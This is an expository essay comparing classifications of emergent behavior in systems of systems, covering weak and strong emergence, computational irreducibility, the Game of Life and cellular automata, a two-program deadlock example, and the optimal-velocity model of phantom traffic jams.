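Adcock and colleagues take SEBoK's three kinds, simple, weak and strong, from the social scientist Scott Page's lecture course *Understanding Complexity* (2009). Simple emergence occurs in "ordered" systems, whose parts combine in a settled way. Page suggests that it is the only kind engineers can predict. Weak emergence occurs in complex systems, and is behavior that the designers expected and either wanted or allowed for. They can't use the characteristics of the individual components to work out how much of it will occur. A racing car's lap time is an example. The team knows that the car will get round the track, but its time depends on the driver, the conditions and wear as well as the design, so the team also needs results from real laps.

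Strong emergence is behavior that nobody expected until it appeared in a simulation, in a test, or in operation under unforeseen conditions, as in the North American blackout of 2003.

This classification separates simple from weak emergence by the complexity of the system, but weak from strong by whether anyone expected the behavior. Suppose designers move a car's battery to the back, forget that this shifts the center of gravity, and learn from a test driver that the front wheels now grip badly. The behavior is simple because the center of gravity is a weighted average in an ordered system, but it is also strong because nobody expected it before the test.

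SEBoK's classification also sorts behavior differently from Maier's. If a simulation produces an unforeseen traffic jam in every run, the jam is weak under Maier's definitions and strong under SEBoK's. The reverse is true of an economic boom. Hochmann and Reich call it strong because no simulation models it correctly, but it would be weak under SEBoK's definition because most people expect a boom sooner or later.

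Adcock and colleagues write that systems of systems are particularly subject to strong emergence, because the constituents were designed to operate independently. That is plausible, since each owner knows one constituent well and may pay little attention to the interactions. They add that "truly unpredictable" emergence is also likely there. That claim needs separate evidence, because people often fail to expect behavior they could have predicted with a short calculation.

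### Feedback between the whole and its parts

Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, sorts behavior by its causes, and in particular by whether the whole acts back on the parts. Fromm gives each of four types a degree of predictability:

- **Type I** has no feedback from the whole to the parts. In a clock, every gear has a fixed role. The pressure of a gas also belongs here, since it depends on many particles and makes no sense for a single one. Fromm calls this type predictable.
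- **Type II** has feedback from the whole to the parts, either damping or amplifying. A high price reduces demand, which brings the price down again. A fad grows because people copy what is already popular. This type is predictable in principle, though not in every detail.
- **Type III** has several feedback loops at once. In some chemical reactions, a substance promotes its own production nearby and suppresses it further away, which produces spots and stripes. Fromm also puts stock markets and evolving ecosystems here, and calls the type chaotic or not predictable at all.
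- **Type IV** is strong emergence, the appearance of a new kind of system with its own code. The two main examples are life, with its genes, and culture, with its languages. This type is not predictable even in principle.

Fromm claims that sorting by predictability instead of feedback gives the same types, but his own examples don't support this. He puts the gliders of Conway's Game of Life in Type III, but a glider on an empty grid repeats its shape every four rounds, one cell further along the diagonal, so anyone can predict that after 400 rounds it will be 100 cells down and 100 across. He puts avalanches in Type I because each grain only pushes its neighbors, yet nobody can reliably predict which falling grain will start a large one.

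Feedback is still useful for deciding where to look for trouble. Kopetz and colleagues describe an industrial plant in which one serious fault sets off many alarms. The messages overload the network and some arrive late. Senders that get no acknowledgment in time send their messages again, which slows the network further until it may collapse. This is Type II emergence with amplifying feedback, and an engineer can see the danger before the plant opens by following the messages around the loop.

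Fromm argues that in Type IV emergence the laws of physics can't determine the forms of life in any useful sense, because there are too many possible proteins for any computer to list. He cites an estimate that all the matter in the universe, working as a computer since the universe began, could have processed about 10¹²⁰ bits. He assumes that a protein is a chain of 60 to 100 amino acids of 20 kinds, although a typical protein has several hundred. A chain of 60 has about 10⁷⁸ possible sequences, and a chain of 93 has more than 10¹²⁰. But the number of possible sequences doesn't show that the behavior of one particular protein can't be derived, just as nobody has to list every possible chess game to work out a mate in two.

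Fromm's toy model of strong emergence is a general-purpose computer built out of patterns in the Game of Life. He calls it strong because the same computation could run on a completely different machine, a property philosophers call autonomy. But every step of the computer follows from the rules of the game, so it would not count as strong emergence for the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers reserves the term for cases where truths about the whole cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Axelsson reports that Chalmers recognizes only one such case, consciousness. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, use "strong" as Chalmers does and "weak" much as Bedau does.

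### What observation of the parts reveals

*A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety* (Bar-Yam, 2004) numbers the types of emergence from 0 to 3. Type 0 is the difference between a list of parts and an assembled system. For example, a count of the atoms of each element in an object doesn't include how they are arranged. Type 1, weak emergence, remains even when the positions and interactions of the parts are known. That detailed description contains the behavior of the whole, as a large sharp photograph contains a small blurry one, but the behavior may be very hard to extract. Type 3 is a relation between a system and its environment, such as a key's ability to open a particular lock.

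Type 2 is the unusual one. It is a constraint on the whole that does not show up in any subset of the parts. Bar-Yam's example has three bits, each ON (1) or OFF (0), and a rule that the number of ON bits must be odd. Of the eight conceivable states, the rule allows four:

| First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four states are equally likely, each bit is ON half the time, and every pair of bits shows the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, as two coin tosses would. An observer therefore has to see all three bits together to notice the rule that any two of them determine the third.

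Bar-Yam's mathematics gives this constraint a distinctive signature. Describing the state takes only 2 bits of information, because the third value follows from the others. Bar-Yam divides this total according to how many components share each piece of it:

- No information belongs to one component alone, since the other two determine its value. This contributes 0.
- If the value of one component is known, the other two determine each other, so they share 1 bit. There are three such pairs, which contributes 3.
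- Without that third value, the members of a pair share nothing. The term for all three together has to cancel the excess, and it comes to −1.

The sum is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, as it should be. Three components that always matched would give 0, 0 and 1. The negative term therefore distinguishes a rule that constrains only the group as a whole from copying.

The rule also affects how the bits respond to outside influence. Flipping one bit would make the number of ON bits even, so the rule blocks it, but flipping two is fine. An observer who watches only the first bit will see it flip on some attempts and not on others, depending on a bit out of view. Bar-Yam compares this with an organization that has a fixed total budget. A department can get more money only if another gives some up, so someone who follows a single department may not see why one request succeeds and the next fails.

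Fromm considers this notion of strong emergence "a bit idiosyncratic", and it has little to do with unpredictability. Computers use parity bits of this kind to detect errors, and an engineer who knows the rule can predict the third bit with certainty. By Bar-Yam's definition, a strongly emergent property must not be present in the interactions between the parts, so whether the example qualifies depends on where the rule comes from. In Bar-Yam's version, the environment selects the allowed states. If a circuit instead computes the third bit from the other two, the rule is present in the interactions between the parts.

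Owners who test every constituent system and every pair can still miss a constraint that involves three systems.

### Novelty, explanation and effort

Kopetz and colleagues avoid the word "strong" in their classification. They first separate emergent phenomena from resultant ones by testing for new concepts, then ask whether anyone can explain the emergent ones. Following the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, they define an explanation as a logical deduction of the phenomenon from starting conditions and general laws. An explanation that uses local rules of thumb instead of general laws is weaker, so there is a continuum between explained and unexplained. Their examples of emergence that is still unexplained are life and the mind.

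They think the behavior of a system of systems built from computers and machines can always be explained in principle. In practice, engineers may not know the full extent of the system or the exact timing of its interactions. Constituents may also influence one another through channels the model leaves out, for example by changing a physical environment that another constituent senses.

Axelsson starts from a more common division. Emergence is nominal if the property makes no sense for a single element but can be computed from the static structure. It is weak if deriving the property takes at least a simulation, and strong if the property can't be derived even in principle. Axelsson then replaces these classes with a continuum of how emergent a behavior is, because they all concern how hard the derivation is. A natural measure would be how fast the computing effort grows with the number of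 elements and relations.

Axelsson points out that this measure has a difficulty, because theories of computational complexity ignore constant factors, which differ a great deal between observers. A simulation that takes one team a night may take another team two years on a slower computer and so miss its deadline. Axelsson advises treating a behavior as underivable if simulating it would take too long, so the behavior is strong for the second team, but it can become weak when that team buys a faster computer.

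Axelsson suggests that engineers use the strength of emergence to choose between designs. If a behavior is only nominally emergent, a fixed design may be enough to ensure it. A weakly emergent behavior probably also needs active control during operation. According to a principle from cybernetics, the controller must be at least as complex as what it controls.

*Mathematical Models of Emergence in Complex System of Systems* (Baldwin, Hostetler and Felder, 2013) sorts behavior directly by predictability. Simple behavior is readily predictable, complicated behavior is predictable in theory but with difficulty, and complex behavior is "truly unpredictable". One of the paper's complex cases is the Lorenz equations, a small set with chaotic solutions. But the equations are deterministic, so exactly the same starting values always give the same solution. Like the weather, they are predictable in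 theory, though forecasts soon fail in practice.

Baldwin and colleagues label another of their cases, the Markov chain, both complicated and complex. A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Both labels fit because one can often calculate exactly what fraction of its time the chain will spend in each state over the long run, but cannot predict which state it will enter next.

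| Scheme | Sorting rule | Meaning of "strong" | Claim about prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier | What a reduced model or a simulation reproduces | Simulation reproduces it inconsistently | A reduced model predicts simple emergence |
| Adcock and colleagues, after Page | Order of the system, then expectation | Nobody expected it before a simulation, a test or operation | Only simple emergence is predictable |
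| Fromm | Feedback | A new kind of system with its own code | Predictability falls from Type I to Type IV |
| Kopetz and colleagues | New concepts, then explanation | Not used | Some behavior is explainable but unpredictable |
| Bar-Yam | What the parts and their interactions reveal | A constraint that no subset shows, or a relation to the environment | Watching subsets cannot reveal a Type 2 constraint |
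| Axelsson | Difficulty of derivation for an observer | Underivable in principle, or too costly to derive in practice | Depends on the observer's knowledge and resources |
| Baldwin and colleagues | Predictability | Not used | Complex behavior is truly unpredictable |
| Chalmers | Deducibility | Not deducible even in principle | No knowledge of the lower level is enough to deduce it |

### One deadlock, several labels

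The two seat-booking programs of Kopetz and colleagues show how much the label can depend on the question. Program A locks the payment record and then the seat list, and program B takes the same locks in the opposite order. Each releases both locks when it finishes. The following order of events stops both:

1. A locks the payment record.
2. B locks the seat list.
3. A asks for the seat list and waits for B to release it.
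4. B asks for the payment record and waits for A to release it.

Neither can finish, so neither will ever release its lock. The order breaks no rule of either program, which proves that deadlock is possible. One can also prove that deadlock would be impossible if both programs had to lock the payment record first. Only the program holding that record could then ask for the seat list, so it could always finish.

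Kopetz and colleagues write only that the system will "sometimes" stop, but engineers could measure or estimate how often. Suppose each program takes a time g between its first lock and its second. They deadlock if they take their first locks less than g apart. If bookings through A and B arrive independently and at random, at average rates a and b, deadlocks will occur at a rate of about 2gab as long as they are rare. With a gap of one millisecond and one booking per minute through each program, that is one deadlock every 30,000 minutes, or about three weeks. If both booking rates rise tenfold, it is one every five hours. A quiet week of testing could miss the problem, and even a correct measurement would no longer apply once a busy holiday sale began.

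Predicting which booking will cause the deadlock would require knowing to the millisecond when customers will press the button. Kopetz and colleagues go further and call deadlock "not predictable, even in theory". They reason that if two processes request the same lock at exactly the same instant, the hardware can hover between two states before it settles, and no theory can predict which process will get the lock.

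Such a tie can matter here. If A already holds the payment record and requests the seat list at the same instant as B, the programs deadlock if B gets the list and carry on if A does. But exact ties are a tiny fraction of the cases. Usually one request clearly comes first, and somebody who knew all the timings could predict the outcome. In those cases the outcome is unpredictable only because data is missing, so the argument from hardware covers only the ties.

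The schemes label the deadlock as follows:

- On SEBoK's scheme it was strong when it first baffled programmers. For a team that knows the danger and allows for it in a complex system, it is weak.
- Fromm's scheme would probably make it Type II, since each program changes a shared environment, the locks, which then restricts the other. That makes it predictable in principle, which contradicts the verdict of Kopetz and colleagues.
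- Kopetz and colleagues count it as emergent and explained.
- For Bar-Yam it is Type 1, because it follows from the programs and the way they interact.
- Axelsson would put it near the weak end for someone who can read both programs, and treat it as strong if the code is secret or there are too many programs to check.
- For Baldwin and colleagues, the possibility of deadlock is simple and its moment is complex, or at least complicated.
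- For Chalmers it isn't strong on any of these questions, since someone with complete knowledge of the lower level could deduce it.

On Maier's scale, too, the possibility of deadlock is simple emergence, because a reduced model that lists only the order of the locks predicts it. Predicting the rate of deadlock takes a calculation or simulation that includes timing. If repeated simulations give a steady rate, there is no reason to call the deadlock strong emergence.

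The deadlock can be harder to find with three programs. Program A locks the payment record and then the seat list, B locks the seat list and then the meal list, and C locks the meal list and then the payment record. All three together can deadlock, but no two of them can, because one of the two can always get its second lock. As in the three-bit example, testing every pair would find nothing. The deadlock is still Type 1, because anyone who writes down the order of the locks can see that it forms a circle.

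### Are the kinds exclusive and exhaustive?

Pratt (2025), in *Driving SoS Engineering*, distinguishes taxonomies from typologies, terms that engineers sometimes use interchangeably. A taxonomy has definite rules that put every item in exactly one class. A typology breaks a concept into dimensions and types, and need not meet those conditions. Pratt analyzed more than 140 typologies relevant to systems of systems and concluded that typologies suit complex, subjective and changing subjects better than taxonomies do. She did not assess classifications of emergence, but her distinction applies easily to them.

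Most of the other classifications fail as taxonomies. The car with the misplaced battery is both simple and strong in SEBoK's scheme. Fromm calls his scheme a universal taxonomy, yet he lists stock market crashes under Type II and the ups and downs of real stock markets under Type III. He also allows that Type III may have forms he hasn't mentioned. Bar-Yam names traffic jams while introducing Type 1 and gives dense traffic flow as an example of Type 2. He also warns that some of the collective behaviors in his first list may need strong emergence. Axelsson's continuum avoids overlap because it has no classes, but it also has no cutoffs for sorting behavior.

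The division into emergent and resultant phenomena comes closest to putting every phenomenon in exactly one class, because a phenomenon of the whole either needs concepts that don't apply to the isolated parts or it doesn't. People may still disagree about whether a concept is new. But the division has little to do with whether a phenomenon can be predicted. Deadlock and a working clock network that tolerates a faulty clock are both emergent, and engineers design the second on purpose.

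Pratt's own typology has five axes, including complexity, context and management, and an engineer describes the same system on each of them. Emergent behavior can be described in the same way. An entry for the booking system might read: "Deadlock possible, proved from the order of the locks; expected about once every three weeks at the present load; exact moment unknown; not anticipated by the team that joined the programs." An engineer could act on each part of that entry, but a reader who saw only "strong emergence" could not tell which part it referred to.

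## What does it mean that behavior can be found only by simulation?

"Only by simulation" can mean that nobody has found a quicker method yet, or that no quicker method exists. Bedau uses the second meaning in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. He calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if no single part could have it and if it can be derived from all the micro facts, but only by simulation. The micro facts are the rules the parts follow, the state and position of every part, whatever enters or leaves the system, and the outcome of any chance events.

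Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone knows them. If someone later found a formula that made simulating a pattern unnecessary, Bedau would conclude that the pattern had never been weakly emergent. Computing speed doesn't matter either, because even an extremely fast calculator would have to go through every step to derive a weakly emergent property. But Bedau allows for degrees of emergence, including a milder kind in which a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice.

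### Following a pattern in the Game of Life

Bedau's main example is Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of an endless grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbors, counting diagonals. All cells change together, by two rules:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbors are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive.

Here is the glider mentioned earlier over four rounds, with # for a live cell:

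```
Start      Round 1    Round 2    Round 3    Round 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The live cell in the top row has only one live neighbor at the start, so it dies. The dead cell at the left of the second row has three, so it comes alive. By round 4 the original shape is back, one cell down and one to the right.

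The R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, is much harder to follow. It spreads, throws off gliders and leaves debris for 1,103 rounds. Then it settles into shapes that stay still or blink, apart from the gliders, which keep moving. Bedau holds that the only way to find out whether it stops growing is to let it run.

The results of some other rules can be calculated without simulation. In Bedau's "Spreading Life", a dead cell comes alive if any neighbor is alive, and live cells never die. A single live cell therefore grows into a square that extends by one cell on every side each round, so after 1,000 rounds the square is 2,001 cells wide and contains 4,004,001 live cells.

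### Why no program can settle every case

Some patterns in the Game of Life die out and others live forever. No program can decide which will happen for every starting pattern, because a general-purpose computer, like the one in Fromm's toy model, can be built out of the game's patterns. Conway proved that such a computer can be built by using streams of gliders as signals and other patterns to combine them, as the logic circuits in a chip do. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, therefore equate asking whether a pattern ever dies out with asking whether a computer program ever stops.

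Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then runs forever if it would and stops if it wouldn't. Given its own text, this second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

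Simulation can't always settle whether a pattern in the Game of Life will die out. If a pattern does die, a long enough run will show it, but a pattern still alive after a million rounds may die in the next round or never. The fate of many individual patterns is still easy to prove. A two-by-two block of live cells on its own lasts forever because each of its cells has three live neighbors, which keeps it alive, and no dead cell beside it has more than two, which is too few to bring it to life. Turing's argument rules out a single method that works for every pattern, but it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular one.

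### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than the process itself takes. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps takes a computation of about a million steps. Bedau treats computational irreducibility as the same thing as weak emergence.

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates a reducible process with a colony that starts as one bacterium and doubles each generation, with no deaths. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 1,048,575 additions to reach the twentieth generation. Doubling the total each generation takes 20 doublings. Calculating 2²⁰ by repeated squaring takes five multiplications (4, 16, 32, 1,024, 1,048,576) and skips most of the generations. If the process were irreducible, there would be no method like the last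 one.

It's hard to show that a process is irreducible. Wolfram ran numerical experiments on automata, which are grids of cells that follow a fixed rule, like the Game of Life, and proposed that most automata with complicated behavior are irreducible. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram gave no formal proof and did not make clear what counts as the same number of steps. The claim that a real system, such as a power grid or a market, is irreducible is usually a conjecture.

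### Where simulation ends and reasoning begins

Bedau's definition also needs a clear line between simulating a system and reasoning about it, and the R pentomino makes that line hard to draw. Running the pattern for 1,103 rounds gives its state in round 1,103. To know that it has stopped growing for good, one must also show that the blocks never change, that the blinking shapes keep returning to the same form and that the departing gliders won't hit anything. These proofs are short, but they cover all future rounds, which no finite run can do. So simulation alone can't establish the standard example of a property derivable only by simulation. The example still fits if the definition only requires simulation to be an indispensable part of the derivation, but then the definition has to specify how much reasoning a derivation may contain and still count as simulation.

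It can also be unclear what counts as a part and how long a step should be. The rules of the Game of Life settle both, but someone modeling road traffic can treat each car as one part or treat the driver, engine and brakes separately, and can use steps of a second or a millisecond. If any choice is allowed, someone could cut a road into two halves, apply one formula to each and call the result a simulation. Measuring how much simulation a behavior needs raises the same problem. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that the philosopher Paul Hovda tried to develop such a measure and acknowledged that the amount might depend on the formal system used for the derivation.

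Someone who has read that R pentominoes stop growing can predict that the next one will stop too, without simulating anything. We could rule this out by requiring the predictor to have good grounds for every premise, since the grounds here come from somebody's earlier simulation. But that requirement would also rule out most engineering simulations, which start from assumptions their builders know to be false, such as that time passes in jumps.

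Bedau calls a behavior weakly emergent if it can be derived from the micro facts only by simulation, and the derivation may not use generalizations from experience. In 3-3 Life, a variant of the Game of Life, a cell needs exactly three live neighbors to be born or to survive. Bedau reports that every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few still or blinking shapes, so it is easy to predict that the next one will too. He still counts this shrinking as weakly emergent, because people learned of it by watching. Engineers can use what they have learned by watching, so a weakly emergent behavior may be quite predictable for them.

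### Coarser questions can have easy answers

Irreducibility concerns the exact state of every cell, which few people need to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a less detailed description can be predictable when the full one isn't. They studied the 256 simplest automata, each a single row of black and white cells. A cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be colored in eight ways, and each can lead to black or white, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

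They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, replaced each block with one coarse cell according to a fixed recipe, and looked for a rule that could update the coarse row without using the original cells. For every starting row, running the original automaton and then coarsening the result had to give exactly the same answer as coarsening first and then running the coarse rule.

They found such a description for 240 of the 256 automata. They don't know whether they failed to find one for the other 16 for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

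Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random but has a simple coarse description. Under this rule a cell is black in the next round if it and both neighbors are black, or if only its left or only its right neighbor is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, which is black only if all three of its cells are black. Under the rule, three adjacent cells can all be black only if they and the cell on each side were all black one round earlier. Three rounds earlier, all nine cells in the block and its two neighboring blocks must have been black. So a coarse cell stays black after three rounds only if it and both its neighbors were black. This lets us predict by hand that a stretch of ten black coarse cells will lose one cell at each end every three rounds and be gone after 15 rounds.

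Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, though. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110 has such a proof. It can act as a general-purpose computer, but its fully predictable coarse description contains almost no information. Rule 110 never produces the five-cell sequence white, black, white, black, white, so if the coarse cell is black only for that sequence, the coarse row is blank after one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this trivial. They found a better case in a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can also act as a general-purpose computer. Its designers had left part of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their current state. A four-state coarse version then stays the same from step to step. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything more complicated.

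Their traffic example is closer to engineering. In rule 184, black cells are cars on a one-lane road, and each car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping cells in pairs gives a coarse automaton with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. An engineer who wants to know where the jams are can use the coarse automaton without tracking individual cars.

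Whether a coarse description exists therefore matters less than whether it covers the question someone wants to answer. The one for rule 146 can be used to predict when solid black stretches vanish, but it gives no information about isolated black cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue from numerical evidence that nearly all automata have some coarse description at a large enough scale, but many of those may be as uninformative as the one for rule 110. Quanta Magazine describes later work that gives formal criteria for when large-scale rules are self-contained. The researchers checked these criteria on neural networks and automata like the Game of Life.

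### A number that the rules don't give away

One of the simplest coarse questions about the Game of Life is what fraction of the cells ends up alive. Schmickl ran the game on a 201 by 201 grid with the edges joined, testing 30 random patterns at each starting density from 0 to 100 percent in one-point steps. Each of the 3,030 runs lasted 5,000 rounds. When between about 7 and 70 percent of the cells started alive, the great majority of runs ended with about 2.9 percent alive. Populations that started below about 3 percent or above 80 percent usually died out.

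Schmickl then tried to derive the 2.9 percent from the rules. Populations should shrink if cells have four or more live neighbors on average and grow if they have three, so they should settle at about 3.5 out of 8, or 43.75 percent. That is 15 times too high. A more careful calculation, which assumes live cells are scattered at random and works out the chance of each number of live neighbors from the density, still gives about 37 percent. Both calculations fail because live cells form blocks, blinkers and other shapes with empty space between them.

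The same rough method did much better on three similar games:

| Game | Dead cell comes alive with | Live cell survives with | Density estimated from the rules | Median density after 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 3 neighbors | 2 or 3 | 44% | 2.9% |
| Variant A | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | 56% | 51% |
| Variant B | 2 | 2 | 31% | 27% |
| Variant C | 4 | 1 to 4 | 56% | 48% |

Bedau also discusses Variant B, which he calls 2-2 Life. He says that only simulation can show exactly which cells will be alive. This is compatible with a crude estimate from the rules coming within four points of the density of live cells.

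Schmickl also fitted an equation that ecologists use for animal populations that collapse when they become too sparse. If N is the number of live cells, the change in one round is

R × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/C) × N.

The population N shrinks if it is below A and otherwise moves towards C. Schmickl set A to 1,000 cells and C to 1,172 cells, which is 2.9 percent of the grid. Schmickl found that R = 0.00075 fitted the simulated populations best, and concludes that the equation captures the level at which the population settles and the collapses at both ends.

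The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The equation gives 2.9 percent because Schmickl put that value into it, as the paper acknowledges. It also does badly when the starting population is very small or very large. A population that starts at 5 percent has about 2,020 cells, which is more than A, so the equation takes it to 2.9 percent. But the simulated runs from 5 percent ended at a median of 0.5 percent. With these values, the equation produces a collapse at the high end only if nearly the whole grid starts alive, so it doesn't produce one from 80 percent.

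Schmickl suggests treating an emergent property as strong until someone produces a model that derives it from the rules of the parts. By that standard, the 2.9 percent is a candidate for strong emergence. But failing to find such a model is weak evidence that none exists, particularly after trying only a few simple ones, and Schmickl doesn't claim to have proved it. The same caution applies to Bedau's statement that only a simulation can show what happens to the R pentomino, because there too people have looked for a shortcut and not found one.

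### Is anything underivable even in principle?

Everything so far follows from the parts, even if only by a long derivation. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only exception, and *Varieties of Emergence* gives two arguments for this. The first is that a colorblind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. The second is that we can coherently imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. If the physical facts implied the facts about consciousness, such a world would be a contradiction, like a triangle with four sides.

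Chalmers thinks that copying a brain state exactly would probably copy the experience too, but only because of an extra law of nature that nobody could work out from physics. He thinks chemistry, biology and economics need no such laws, because a being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce everything in them from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness. He also mentions that quantum measurement, under some interpretations, may be a case of large-scale conditions affecting what small things do.

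Bedau doubts that even one case of strong emergence has scientific support. Nearly all attempts to give scientific evidence for it rely on the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's account of consciousness, which was already more than thirty years old when Bedau wrote. Bedau grants that consciousness still resists explanation in terms of its parts, but notes that this might only reflect ignorance. Many philosophers also object that strong emergence would break the rule that every physical effect has a physical cause. There is some historical support for these doubts too. According to *Emergent Properties*, the view that new laws appear at higher levels lost popularity soon after Broad's 1925 book, when quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry began to connect levels that had seemed separate.

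The dispute is over whether being unable to imagine a deduction shows that there isn't one. Physicalists, who think that the physical facts determine all the others, can reply that the scientist who finally sees red learns a new way of knowing a fact already in the textbooks. Chalmers would answer that what red looks like is a further fact. No experiment proposed so far decides between these views. On either view, complete knowledge of the equipment and of what people do would be enough to deduce the behavior of a power grid or an air traffic system.

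### What an engineer can still predict

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction must cover every case, reach arbitrarily far ahead or be perfectly precise. No science meets that standard. Weather forecasts are useful even though they are sometimes wrong and can't reach a year ahead. If "unpredictable" meant "not perfectly predictable", every physical system would be unpredictable and the word wouldn't distinguish one from another.

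That seems right, but it doesn't show that a useful approximate prediction exists for any particular irreducible system. A safety engineer may need the detail that a coarse description leaves out. In the Game of Life, according to Bedau, changing a single cell can completely change what happens everywhere else, so a simulation that starts from a slightly wrong state may not predict what the real system does.

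If a behavior really can be found only by simulation, no formula gives its exact outcome without working through the steps in between. Irreducibility limits how many of those steps can be skipped, but a computer can still work through them faster than the real system does. A computer that simulates a day of power flows in ten minutes gives operators nearly a day's warning, provided that the model and the starting data are good enough. Many runs can also show how often an event happens, as in the blackout example earlier, even if no run gives its date.

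Irreducibility also does not prevent someone from proving that a particular design is safe. No program can determine the safety of every possible design, but engineers can choose designs they are able to analyze. For most real systems, nobody has proved that shortcuts are impossible, so "only by simulation" means that nobody has found one yet.

Sometimes a useful prediction doesn't depend on the details. Bedau imagines a transit strike that puts enough extra cars on the road to push traffic past a critical density. Predicting which car will block which would require following every car. But a jam would have formed even if different people had been driving, and a planner who knows the critical density and hears about the strike the night before can predict that everyone will be late for work.

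## Which emergent behaviors can be derived by analysis alone?

The planner who hears about the transit strike needs to know the road's critical density, at which phantom jams start to form. These jams form without an accident, roadworks or a narrowing of the road. A short calculation can find the critical density using only the speed drivers want at each distance from the car ahead and how quickly they correct their speed.

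### The optimal-velocity model

The model first appeared in *Dynamical model of traffic congestion and numerical simulation* (1995). Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, write it as one equation for each car:

acceleration = a × (V(h) − v)

Here v is the car's speed, and h is the distance from its front bumper to the front bumper of the car ahead. V(h) is the speed the driver wants at that distance, and a measures how strongly the driver corrects. If a is 2 per second, a driver going 1 meter per second too slowly accelerates at 2 meters per second squared.

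If all the cars are the same distance apart and drive at the speed V gives for that distance, nobody has a reason to accelerate and the flow can continue indefinitely. But drivers make small mistakes. Suppose one car's position wobbles slightly, with a period of P seconds, and let ω = 2π/P. Let f be the slope V′(h), which is how much speed a driver adds for each extra meter of distance. For small wobbles, the equation gives the size of the follower's wobble divided by the leader's:

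ratio = 1 / √[(1 − ω²/(af))² + (ω/f)²]

The wobble grows if the expression under the root is less than 1. Multiplying it out shows that this happens when

ω² < a(2f − a)

If f is a/2 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so every wobble shrinks as it passes back through the traffic. If f is more than a/2, slow enough wobbles grow with each car, so steady flow is unstable when V′(h) > a/2. The flow breaks down when the speed drivers want depends strongly on distance but they are slow to reach it. They brake late, and by then they have to brake harder than the driver in front did.

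Bando and colleagues set a to 2.0 per second and use a curve they had fitted to data from Japanese motorways, in meters and seconds:

V(h) = 16.8 × [tanh(0.0860 × (h − 25)) + 0.913]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The desired speed is therefore zero at 7 meters, rises fastest at 25 meters and levels off at about 115 km/h. The limit a/2 is 1.0 per second, which gives these results:

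| Distance h | Steady speed | V′(h) | Ratio for a wobble of 6.7 seconds | Steady flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 107 km/h | 0.38 | 0.40 | Stable |
| 25 m | 55 km/h | 1.44 | 1.05 | Unstable |
| 15 m | 13 km/h | 0.74 | 0.75 | Stable |

At 40 meters, each driver passes on 40 percent of the wobble, so only about 6 percent is left after three cars. At 25 meters, each driver adds 5 percent, which is hardly noticeable in one car but makes the wobble 2.7 times as large after 20 cars and 12 times as large after 50. Traffic is unstable at spacings of about 18 to 32 meters. To avoid this range on this road, the planner would have to keep the density below about 31 cars per kilometer in each lane. *An accident?* (2008), a press release from the Institute of Physics, suggests that toll roads could use this kind of limit and admit only as many cars as they can carry without jams.

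The formula holds only while the wobbles are small. Bando and colleagues simulated cars on a circuit to find out what a finished jam looks like. The traffic settled into a pattern of alternating dense and sparse stretches that moved backwards at a constant speed. Giving the drivers a reaction delay of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds made little difference, but at 0.4 seconds some cars drove backwards, so the model was no longer realistic. Analysis therefore shows whether a jam can grow out of steady traffic, while its final shape came from simulation, and neither method predicts when a real driver will make the first mistake.

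### Experiments on a ring road

Traffic jams can form without a bottleneck, though some traffic engineers believed that every jam had one, even if nobody had found it. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues tested this by having 22 drivers follow one another at about 30 km/h around a flat circular track with no bottleneck. The track was 230 meters long, and the drivers started evenly spaced. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that a jam emerged after roughly 10 minutes. It moved backwards around the track at about the speed of jams on real highways.

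This supports the mechanism in the model, but not the motorway numbers. The cars on the track were about 10.5 meters apart. At that distance the motorway curve gives a desired speed of 4 km/h and a slope of 0.4, so the cars would have crawled along steadily if that curve applied. Drivers evidently accept much shorter distances on a test track than on a motorway. Predicting the jam from the formula would require measuring V and a for the drivers on the track.

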